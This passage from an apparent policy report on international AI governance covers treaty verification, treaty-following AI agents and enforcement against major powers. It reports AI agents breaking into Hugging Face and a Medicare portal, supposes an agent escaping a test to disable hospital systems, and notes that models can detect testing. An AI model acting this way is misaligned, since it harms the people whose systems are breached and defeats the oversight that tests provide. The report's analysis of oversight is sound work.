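A secret project needs skilled people, and there aren't many of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Their draft agreement would protect anyone who reported a violation in good faith, cancel secrecy clauses that forbade such reports, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

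These methods need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff and threatened their relatives. The draft also relies on American and Chinese intelligence, and its members would promise not to obstruct one another's satellites and other remote monitoring. Intelligence would probably be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors, whose findings would be better evidence for a tribunal than the intelligence itself.

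Most of the technical methods are much less ready than the human ones:

| Method | State of development in 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and chip counts | Usable now, if governments allow access |
| Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Satellite images | In use; much less reliable below about 10,000 H100s |
| Power sensors | Tested on single chips |
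| Devices that intercept data between chips | Proposed; important design problems remain |
| Repeating declared training to check it | Proposed; needs computers both sides trust and protection against faked records |
| Security features inside chips | Some are common, but not yet secure enough for this purpose |

Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop features inside chips that could withstand cheating by a capable government. Until then, they would rely on people at the sites.

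### What compute limits miss

If algorithms keep improving at their recent rate, in three years 16 chips could do work in under two months that would take them four years today. The agency could lower its limits to compensate, but it would then have to find much smaller sites.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's limit, and many of these are openly available. Gomes points out that removing their safeguards takes so little compute that it would fall below any practical threshold.

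Judging how someone uses a model is harder still. A power sensor may show that a chip is running inference, but it can't show whether the model is summarising medical records or attacking a hospital. It would probably have shown nothing unusual while OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face. Inspectors would need the agents' instructions and logs, which could contain private or classified information. Even then, they might not be able to tell whether a search for software flaws was part of an attack or an effort to repair a network.

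A rule about testing would be easier to check than a rule about every use. Baker and colleagues give the example of a treaty that requires developers to test whether a new model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain before they deploy it widely. Inspectors could confirm the test results and check that the deployed model was the one tested, without reading everyone's conversations. The treaty's effectiveness would depend on how well the tests measured the risk.

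#### Military secrecy

Armed forces and intelligence agencies would be reluctant to open their data centres to a rival. The draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might consider this unfair. The arrangement could also give a government a reason to move its most dangerous work to a military base.

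Sensors could also be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the structure of AI models, and even their trained parameters, from physical signals. But their own detector worked almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements per second. A treaty might therefore permit only slow sensors, if further tests showed that they revealed much less about the models.

### Why autonomous weapons are harder to check

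Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, whereas an autonomous drone can run on one small computer. Such a drone may differ only in its software from one whose targets a person chooses.

Inspectors would have to examine a drone's software to apply the experts' definition of September 2026, and governments such as Turkey's would probably resist that. An army could also add a banned mode in an update the day after an inspection. Ukraine alone makes more than a million drones a year, so inspecting a sample would reveal little about the software on the rest.

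A drone's hardware sometimes suggests that it operated autonomously, as with the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia, which lacked antennas. But a drone with a working radio can also have an autonomous mode that takes over when jamming cuts the connection.

It may be more practical to investigate individual strikes. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep tamper-proof records of how a person controlled each attack. Each army would give an international body a digital fingerprint of every record. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the record but does not reveal its contents. If a strike later caused a dispute, the army would have to produce the matching record.

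This would let an army keep most of its operations secret while making it harder to invent a human decision afterwards. An army that used a banned mode could choose not to make a record, but the lack of a fingerprint for a known strike would be suspicious. Investigators would still have to establish which side had launched the drone, and in a war both sides may deny it.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

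*Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building treaty rules into the AI systems that governments use. An agent would obey its government except when an instruction would breach a particular treaty. The article presents this as a way for states to make credible promises without such intrusive monitoring. The proposal covers agents that governments deploy, not those of private companies, so it would not have applied to the Medicare breach.

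The idea has some basis in current practice, since developers already train models to follow written principles. It could help a government that wanted to comply but could not supervise thousands of agents at once. For example, an agent managing exports could refuse to send chips to an undeclared site even if a careless official had approved the order.

Verification would be much harder if a government wanted to cheat. It could show inspectors an agent that obeyed the treaty, then retrain it to disobey or run a different one. It could also lie to the agent about the facts, or divide a banned operation among several agents so that each part looked harmless. Passing a test would not prove that an agent would comply in use, because some models can detect when they are being tested.

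The agents would also have to interpret the treaty. Two governments' agents might read the same clause differently, since each would probably have learned from material its own government chose. One option in the article is to apply the usual international rules of treaty interpretation, and another is to give the treaty special rules and its own arbitral body. Arbitrators could settle a clause's meaning for future cases, but an agent might have to act long before they ruled.

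Neither the government that owns the agents nor a rival could verify them in a way that both would trust. The best verifier would probably be a joint technical body with experts from both sides. It could test an agent, record a digital fingerprint of the approved model, and use secure chips to confirm that the government was running that version. Inspectors might then not need to see the government's orders to its agents, which would be an advantage for military systems. But the necessary chip features are not ready, and the body would still have to make sure that the government was not running other agents on hidden chips.

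## What can these bodies do when a major power refuses?

Proof that a government was running banned AI agents on hidden chips would not make it stop. The United States or China could refuse to cooperate in several ways, most of them lawful.

The simplest way for a major power to refuse is to withhold consent, since a state that has accepted neither a treaty nor a court's jurisdiction has no ruling to defy. In 1972 the People's Republic of China rejected the declaration by which its predecessor had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction, and it has never made one of its own.

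A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, which excludes or changes part of the treaty for that state. The United States joined the Genocide Convention in 1988 on the condition that no dispute involving it could go to the ICJ without its specific consent. When Yugoslavia sued over NATO's bombing in 1999, the judges dropped the case against the United States within weeks because of that reservation.

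A major power may later withdraw from a court's jurisdiction, often after losing a case. In 2004 the ICJ ruled for Mexico in a case about Mexican prisoners on death row in the United States, and the next year the United States left the protocol that had given the court jurisdiction. Withdrawing prevents new cases but does not cancel existing judgments.

A government can also stay away from the hearings. The ICJ may then continue, but must satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded. Its judgment still binds the absent state.

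### The veto and Article 94

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a permanent member vetoes a Security Council decision only by voting against it, so it can let the decision pass by abstaining. Britain and France last cast a veto in 1989, but China, Russia and the United States still do so regularly.

The Security Council easily passes resolutions that require no concessions from its permanent members. In July 2025 it unanimously urged all states to make effective use of arbitration, courts and the other peaceful means of settling disputes in the UN Charter, according to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2788 (2025), Security Council Seeks to Bolster UN Toolkit* (2025). The resolution did not require any of the five permanent members to accept a tribunal for any particular dispute.

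Article 94 of the UN Charter obliges every UN member to comply with ICJ judgments in cases to which it is a party. If the losing state doesn't comply, the other party can go to the Security Council, which may recommend or order measures but doesn't have to. A permanent member can veto measures to enforce a judgment against itself, because the Charter's requirement that parties to a dispute abstain applies to votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, and Article 94 is in a different chapter. The Council has never ordered measures under Article 94, and the article does not cover arbitral awards.

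Abolishing the veto would require the consent of the five countries that hold it, because all of them must ratify any change to the UN Charter. China says it wants more seats for developing countries, but in October 2026 it opposed a timetable for reform and early negotiations on a text, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026).

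### Nicaragua v. United States

In early 1984 the CIA had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours as part of the United States' campaign against the left-wing Sandinista government. Three days before Nicaragua sued, the United States tried to exclude Central American disputes from its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction, with immediate effect. But it had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice before ending that acceptance, and the judges ruled that the promise was binding. The United States stopped taking part in the case in January 1985.

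On 27 June 1986 the International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by supporting the contras. It told the United States to stop and to pay compensation. Congress instead gave final approval that autumn to $100 million in aid for the contras. Nicaragua went to the Security Council twice, the second time relying expressly on Article 94 of the UN Charter, and each time the United States vetoed the resolution, casting the only vote against it, with eleven in favour. The General Assembly then called for full compliance by 94 votes to three, with 47 abstentions.

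Congress ended military aid to the contras in 1988, but a regional peace plan and a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran probably had more to do with that than the judgment did. In 1990 Nicaraguans voted the Sandinistas out. The new government needed American aid, and in September 1991 it dropped the case before the court had decided how much compensation the United States owed, and the United States never paid any.

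It did not abandon the court altogether, and later defended itself there against Iran and Mexico.

### The South China Sea award

The Philippines began arbitration against China in January 2013, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China refused to take part or appoint an arbitrator, so the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea filled the empty places on the panel, as the convention allows. China later attacked the panel's legitimacy, partly because the president who made the appointments was Japanese.

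In their award of 12 July 2016, the arbitrators ruled largely against China. They found no legal basis for its claim to historic rights over resources within the "nine-dash line", which takes in most of the South China Sea. They also found that it had violated Philippine rights by building on Mischief Reef and keeping Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal. They did not decide who owned the islands.

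China called the award null and void. It was also lucky that the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, wanted Chinese investment and set the ruling aside. That October China let Filipino fishermen return to the shoal. It presented this as a favour to a friendly government, though it looked like partial compliance. China kept its artificial islands and later installed missiles on them.

The favour did not last. After Ferdinand Marcos Jr. succeeded Duterte in 2022 and took a firmer line with China, Chinese ships regularly used water cannon against Philippine vessels. A Filipino sailor lost a thumb in a clash in June 2024. In September 2025 China announced a nature reserve at Scarborough Shoal.

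The award changed other countries' legal positions. Indonesia relied on it in a note to the UN in 2020, and the United States adopted its main findings that July. China still controls the reefs, but has not persuaded its neighbours to accept the claim it uses to justify that control.

### How often do states comply?

Most states obey most judgments. Colter Paulson examined fourteen ICJ cases decided after 1987 and reported in 2004 that compliance had been seriously incomplete in five. The same year, Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams put compliance over the court's whole history at about two-thirds. In 2007 Sara McLaughlin Mitchell and Paul Hensel compared attempts to settle disputes over territory, rivers and maritime areas, and found that governments were more likely to carry out a settlement from a court or arbitrators than one they had negotiated alone.

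These figures would be a poor guide to how the United States or China would respond to a ruling on AI. The samples are small, and researchers have to decide whether late or partial compliance counts. Governments also choose which disputes to submit. Two neighbours that ask a court to draw a boundary usually want the dispute settled, but a state that expects to lose something vital tries to prevent the case from starting.

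The permanent members of the Security Council have a mixed record of compliance. In 2013 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Russia to release a Greenpeace ship and its crew. Russia boycotted the hearings and denied that the order bound it, but it freed the crew within weeks under an amnesty, released the ship the next year and paid 2.7 million euros in 2019 to settle the dispute. These were small concessions. The Nicaragua and South China Sea rulings would have required the United States and China to give up policies they considered important to their security, and limits on advanced AI would require the same of a major power.

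### How the United States stopped WTO appeals

A major power can also disable a tribunal it has already accepted. The WTO's Appellate Body had seven members, and three had to hear each appeal. Appointments required consensus among all WTO governments. The Obama administration blocked one reappointment in 2016, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked every vacancy from being filled. On 11 December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear an appeal.

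American officials complained that the World Trade Organization's appeal judges missed their 90-day deadline, treated their own earlier rulings as precedent, and created obligations that governments had never agreed to, especially in rulings on tariffs against unfairly cheap imports. Other governments shared some of these complaints but wanted to reform the appeals body while it kept working.

A government that loses a case at the World Trade Organization can now block the ruling by appealing, because the ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending and nobody can hear the appeal. The United States appealed "into the void" in this way in January 2023, after panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

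In 2020 the European Union, China and others began using an old clause that lets WTO members settle disputes by arbitration as a substitute. They agreed in advance that three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten would hear any appeal between them, normally within 90 days. The first award, in December 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen chips from Europe. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled largely for the EU against China over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. By then the arrangement covered 57 WTO members, including Britain, Japan and each EU country counted separately.

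The United States is not one of them, so the substitute could not decide an American dispute with China, such as the one that China brought to the WTO in December 2022 over American controls on advanced chips. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to judge its national security.

Drafters of an AI treaty could at least prevent a repeat of the blockade by borrowing a rule from ordinary arbitration between states, in which an outside authority appoints an arbitrator when one is missing. Under that rule, a single member could not empty a standing AI tribunal by blocking appointments, although it could still leave.

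### What the United States wants

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, repeated this at the Security Council the next day. Kratsios had already rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the Council a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

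One of their reasons is democratic. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Kratsios argued that the American people's representatives should regulate on their behalf and that other governments should do the same for their own people. Another reason is competition with China. Trump said the United States was ahead "by a lot" and that whoever won in AI would win overall. He also doubts the danger. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports that he compared people who warn that AI could kill everyone to those who warned about global warming.

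Kratsios also made a practical objection. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, as quoted in the Indian Express article *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted the UN to share good practice so that each country could build its own expertise.

The United States also has a commercial interest. At a session on American AI exports in New Delhi in February, Kratsios told governments that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology instead of waiting until they could build everything themselves, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

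The democratic argument is strong against a world regulator with broad powers, because many governments that vote at the UN have never faced a free election. It is weaker when harm crosses borders, because Australians cannot vote on the American rules that govern the company whose agent entered their Medicare portal. The point about expertise is also fair, but the UN created its Scientific Panel to provide some expertise, and the United States voted against appointing it.

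The American refusal has limits. Kratsios said the United States supported diplomacy on new technology as long as dialogue did not "drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the United States sent a White House adviser to the Geneva Dialogue in July. At home, a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release.

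### What China wants

At the same Council meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a consensus-based global system "as soon as possible", with technical standards and emergency procedures, according to CNews. On military AI, he said humans must always keep the final decision and states should avoid an arms race (etnet, *中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化*, 2026). In a November debate on technology and conflict, he said the UN should be the main channel for governing technology, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad.

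This position also serves China's interests. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Fu attacked exclusive technology "cliques" and insisted that every state may choose its own AI products on market principles. Such a rule would help Chinese companies sell to countries that the United States is pressing not to buy from them. In November he warned governments against stretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers, of which American chip controls are the obvious example.

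China is also seeking a leading role among developing countries. In July, 29 states signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Tanner and colleagues.

The qualification "consensus-based" matters because it would let China block any rule it disliked, as Russia and others have done in the weapons talks. China also did not sign the appeal for binding safety measures that more than 20 countries issued before the Assembly met. Its speeches support UN talks, but they are not evidence that it would let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre or accept a ruling against itself.

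Russia's position is closer to the American one than its criticism of the West suggests. According to Xinhua, Russia's delegate told the Council that each state should decide for itself how humans keep control of AI, and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus.

### Leaving organisations and not paying for them

On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum withdrawing the United States from 66 international bodies, 31 of them within the UN. The list includes the climate panel that some people want to use as a model for AI assessments, and the International Law Commission, which wrote the rules on state responsibility. It also includes two smaller groups that work on internet freedom and cybersecurity. The United States left the World Health Organization later that month and had given notice to leave UNESCO at the end of the year. In September Trump urged other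 countries to leave the International Criminal Court (Kelemen, *Trump lays out his agenda as middle powers call for more cooperation*, 2026).

The withdrawals are selective. The United States remains in the UN itself, the IAEA, the chemical weapons organisation and ICAO, and it uses the Security Council when doing so helps it. In his September speech, Trump thanked the Council for endorsing his Gaza plan, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026).

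Unpaid contributions may do more damage than the departures. In a letter to member states in January 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse". Members ended 2025 owing a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget, and he expected cash to run out by July. The United States, which is supposed to pay 22% of that budget, owed about $2.2 billion by early February, including its bill for the new year. China's share is 20%, and it has often paid late.

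The UN was still operating in the autumn, but the General Assembly had cut its 2026 budget by about 7%, to 3.45 billion dollars. An inspectorate for advanced AI would need expensive specialists and equipment. If its budget depended on the two countries it mainly inspected, either could also stop it by withholding money. The UN Charter's penalty for arrears is mild. A member two full years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but a permanent member keeps its veto in the Security Council.

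### What could other governments do?

Suppose China traced an attack on its electricity grid to AI agents run by an American company, and the United States refused to hand over the logs or let a tribunal hear the case. The Security Council could not order it to do either. China would still have some options, and so would the United States if the positions were reversed.

#### A vote in the General Assembly

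The 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution lets the Assembly meet in emergency session and recommend measures, including sanctions, when a veto stops the Council from acting. Since 2022 the Assembly has had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. A vote by a large majority would embarrass the United States but would not obtain the logs.

The Assembly could be more useful in gathering evidence. In December 2016, after Russia repeatedly protected Syria in the Council, the Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create a body that collects evidence of crimes there. National prosecutors have since used its files. A similar team for AI incidents could examine China's damaged systems and ask network operators in other countries for their records. The team would have no access to the American company's servers, and China might not want foreigners examining its power grid.

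#### An advisory opinion

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ what states must do about climate change. The judges answered unanimously in July 2025 that customary law requires states to use due diligence to prevent serious harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. That duty applies even to states outside the climate treaties.

An opinion on a similar question about AI could fill one of the largest gaps in the present law by settling whether a government must take reasonable steps to stop companies' AI agents from attacking other countries. But the climate opinion took 28 months, and within six months of it the United States gave notice that it was leaving the main climate treaty's system. An opinion on AI would do almost nothing for China in this dispute, though it would be more useful to whoever brought the next one.

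An ICJ advisory opinion can slowly build pressure, even on a permanent member of the Security Council. In 2019 the court advised that Britain should end its control of the Chagos Islands, and the General Assembly voted 116 to six to give Britain six months to do so. Britain ignored the deadline, opened talks in 2022, and in May 2025 signed a treaty to hand the islands to Mauritius and lease back the military base there. Trump's criticism of the deal in January 2026 put its ratification in doubt.

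#### Rules that work without enforcement

The United States and China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but have not ratified it. The treaty has never taken effect, yet neither country announced a nuclear explosion in the next twenty-five years. Each had reason to hold back as long as the other did, and earthquake sensors would have revealed a large test. This restraint could end, as Trump called in October 2025 for American testing to resume.

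A rule against AI attacks on power grids might work the same way, because both countries are vulnerable and an attack has visible effects. A limit on training would be harder to sustain, since each side would suspect the other of secretly breaking it.

Companies can also follow a rule that their government rejects. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei told the Council Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he asked for international reporting of serious incidents. If American companies had agreed to share logs after an attack, China might get them without winning any legal argument. But the agreement would be voluntary, and the US government could forbid the disclosure on security grounds.

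#### The cost to reputation

*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI alone with even Xi Jinping's position. Isolation matters only if other governments act on it. China's conduct in the South China Sea helped persuade the Philippines to give American forces access to four more bases in 2023. This was a real setback for China, but the clashes at sea probably did more to cause it than China's rejection of the arbitration award.

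In the power grid case, an American refusal to investigate would barely reduce Beijing's trust in the United States, which is already low. The governments that matter are those deciding whose AI to buy or whose standards to adopt, and a refusal could make them doubt that they would get help if an American agent attacked them. But many would go on buying whatever worked best. Delangue told the Council that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company defended itself with a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones.

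## Would bilateral deals, small groups or regional treaties work better?

In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI. The same week, he agreed with Xi Jinping to hold talks on AI's risks. A government that refuses supervision by the whole UN may still want an understanding with its main rival or a few allies. Such agreements are quicker to reach, but they leave out most of the countries that AI could harm, and few provide a way to settle disputes.

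### What the United States and China have agreed

Biden and Xi promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Each government published the promise in its own account of the meeting, in nearly the same words. Neither government explained what human control required or offered the other a way to check whether it was complying. Officials from the two countries had held one round of talks on AI in Geneva that May, but they did not hold a second before Biden left office.

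The two governments also published nearly identical texts on the dialogue and incident channel of September 2026, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces. The main difference is that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

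The dialogue is part of US-China trade talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead both the dialogue and the talks, and they held the first AI session during trade meetings between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This link gives the dialogue senior leaders who meet often, but a tariff dispute could interrupt it.

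Bessent has said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to private groups (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In a speech on 10 November, he also said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

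Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This agreement covers much more than the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons, but it is less reliable because neither government put it in a written statement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. In the Chinese state news agency's account, relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI "under human control". The agreement also probably would not have covered an attack as small as the half-dozen drones sent to Zaporizhzhia.

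The second session of the dialogue was due by the end of November, but it is unclear from public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting whether that session took place. The US and China continued to compete. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

### What can a hotline prevent?

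During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, it could take half a day to send, decode and translate a message between Washington and Moscow. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct telegraph line, known as the hotline.

The hotline's first serious test came in the Six-Day War of 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast and killed 34 of its crew. American aircraft carriers launched planes towards the ship. The Soviet Union supported Egypt and had warships nearby, so it might have taken the planes for the start of an American intervention. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain that the planes were going to investigate the attack. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that he had passed the message on to Egypt's president.

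This removed an obvious cause of misunderstanding, though nobody can prove that it prevented a clash. It did not settle the underlying quarrel. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer.

An AI channel could help in a similar way after an accident. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and shuts down a Shanghai hospital's computers. Chinese investigators trace the attack to American servers and suspect the US government. US officials could use the channel to tell them promptly that it was an accident, which servers to block and how to remove the agent. This would be most useful in the first few hours, before Beijing had decided how to respond.

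But unlike Johnson, who knew where his planes were going, a government may not know what a company's AI agent is doing. OpenAI took nearly two months to record the Medicare breach. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, argues that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

They would also have to agree on what to report. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's test but not Chan's. A low threshold would give earlier warnings but also produce many trivial ones and expose more of the companies' weaknesses. By 17 November neither government had said publicly what it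 would report, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The government that receives a warning also has to believe it. A state that had attacked the hospital deliberately could also call it an accident. In 1967 Soviet ships could watch what the American planes did, but Chinese officials can't see inside an American AI company. A warning would be more convincing if it came with logs they could compare with the hospital's own records. Sharing those logs might reveal how the agent worked, which is why Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on protecting sensitive information.

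Finally, a crisis channel helps only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September agreement also included faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The military work could matter as much as the AI channel, because an army that sees its networks failing is unlikely to wait for a call between treasury officials.

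### What the AI summits promised and delivered

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also commissioned a scientific report on these risks, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026.

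Leading companies also agreed at Bletchley to let governments test new models before release. Progress was slower. The American institute for AI testing signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only in May 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. All these agreements are voluntary.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. The frameworks would describe the risks each company considered intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Four more companies signed later, and by spring 2025 about a dozen of the twenty had published a framework. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing a model before publishing full safety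 information. Google denied it, and there was no procedure for deciding who was right.

Governments at the Seoul summit had also promised to work on common thresholds for severe risks. They announced none at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the host put more emphasis on investment and public benefit. About sixty countries, including China, signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. More than eighty countries, including China and this time the United States, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration listed voluntary initiatives and set no limits on dangerous models.

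The summits' promises about safety became vaguer as more countries took part. The larger number of participants was one reason, but a new American administration had also taken office, and the later hosts cared more about growth and access to AI.

#### The G7

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, is smaller and more united, but its AI agreements are voluntary too. In October 2023 it published a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima process. About twenty organisations had filed public reports on their practices by spring 2025. Officials updated the reporting system in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts from that June's summit in Évian, France, did not mention it. The leaders did agree on measures to protect children, including action against AI-generated abuse material. This was easier to agree on than general rules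 for powerful models because the subject is narrow and voters in all seven countries mostly agree on it.

#### The network of safety institutes

National AI safety institutes employ technical staff to test models. An international network of these institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have run several joint tests, partly to find out why different teams get different results from the same model. This work is useful preparation for an agreement, since governments can't enforce a common limit if the same model passes a test in Singapore and fails it in London.

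The network has no authority to make a company cooperate or to overrule a member, and China does not belong to it. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The new name fits what the members do, but it also suggests that they have given up the idea of acting as a joint regulator.

### The Council of Europe's convention

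The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires governments to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they must assess risks and give people a way to complain about serious harm.

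Countries outside Europe can join the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign, and Canada and Japan followed. But the convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. None had done so by its first anniversary.

Article 3 of the convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet in use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. If Australia and the United States were both parties, they could argue about whether the research exception covered the Medicare breach, because the agent was an internal model but had entered a health portal. Governments can apply the convention's duties to private companies or deal with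 the risks in some other way.

Under Article 29, parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, which may include help from the conference of the parties. One side therefore can't force the other to accept arbitration.

Europe already has stronger institutions for some of these disputes. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated a protester's rights by using facial recognition to find and arrest him in the Moscow metro. The court had jurisdiction because the arrest took place in 2019, while Russia was still bound by the European human rights convention. Russia had left the system before the ruling, so the decision did little to change its behaviour.

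The EU's AI Act goes further than the treaty. It is law in all 27 member states, and the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. But the Act exempts military systems, and the EU can make such rules only because its members, over decades, gave it the power to legislate. Few other regions would soon agree to give a regional body that power.

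### Rival groups led by China and the United States

China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later. China presents the organisation as a partnership that will help countries build their own AI. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which specialists noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed. Some of the specialists thought the organisation was mainly for show, and that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

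The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. By June 2026 its non-binding declaration had 24 signatories, including the EU, Germany and Argentina. The US government is also planning a system to record the origin of chips and speed them through ports, starting with Panama. An inspectorate could use these records to look for hidden data centres, although Washington designed the system for trade.

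Neither group has agreed limits on dangerous AI, but both could affect safety by giving governments a reason to choose a side. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica want reassurance that they will keep access to American models. A country that depends on one power for chips or models may hesitate to support an investigation into that power.

### One central institution or many overlapping ones?

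The smaller arrangements differ more in what they can bind than in how they settle disputes:

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Binding duties | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and channel | Two governments | None | Talks |
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU in 2023, more than 80 countries in 2026 | None | No procedure |
| G7 code of conduct | Companies that volunteer | None | No procedure |
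| Safety institute network | Ten founding members | None | Discussion among experts |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify, in Europe or elsewhere | Human rights duties, but not for defence | Negotiation or other means both sides accept |
| EU AI Act | 27 EU members | Detailed rules and fines, but not for military systems | EU courts |

#### Speed

Small groups have worked faster than the UN. Britain and its partners published a full scientific report on AI risk fourteen months after the Bletchley summit. The UN's Scientific Panel published its first report in July 2026, nearly three years after Guterres appointed the advisers who recommended creating the Panel. Bengio led the British-backed report and co-chaired the Panel, so the difference in speed was mostly due to the UN's slower procedures.

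Having several institutions also gives governments something to fall back on if one fails, which a single AI agency would not. When the United States stopped WTO appeals, for example, willing governments set up their own arbitration.

#### Forum shopping

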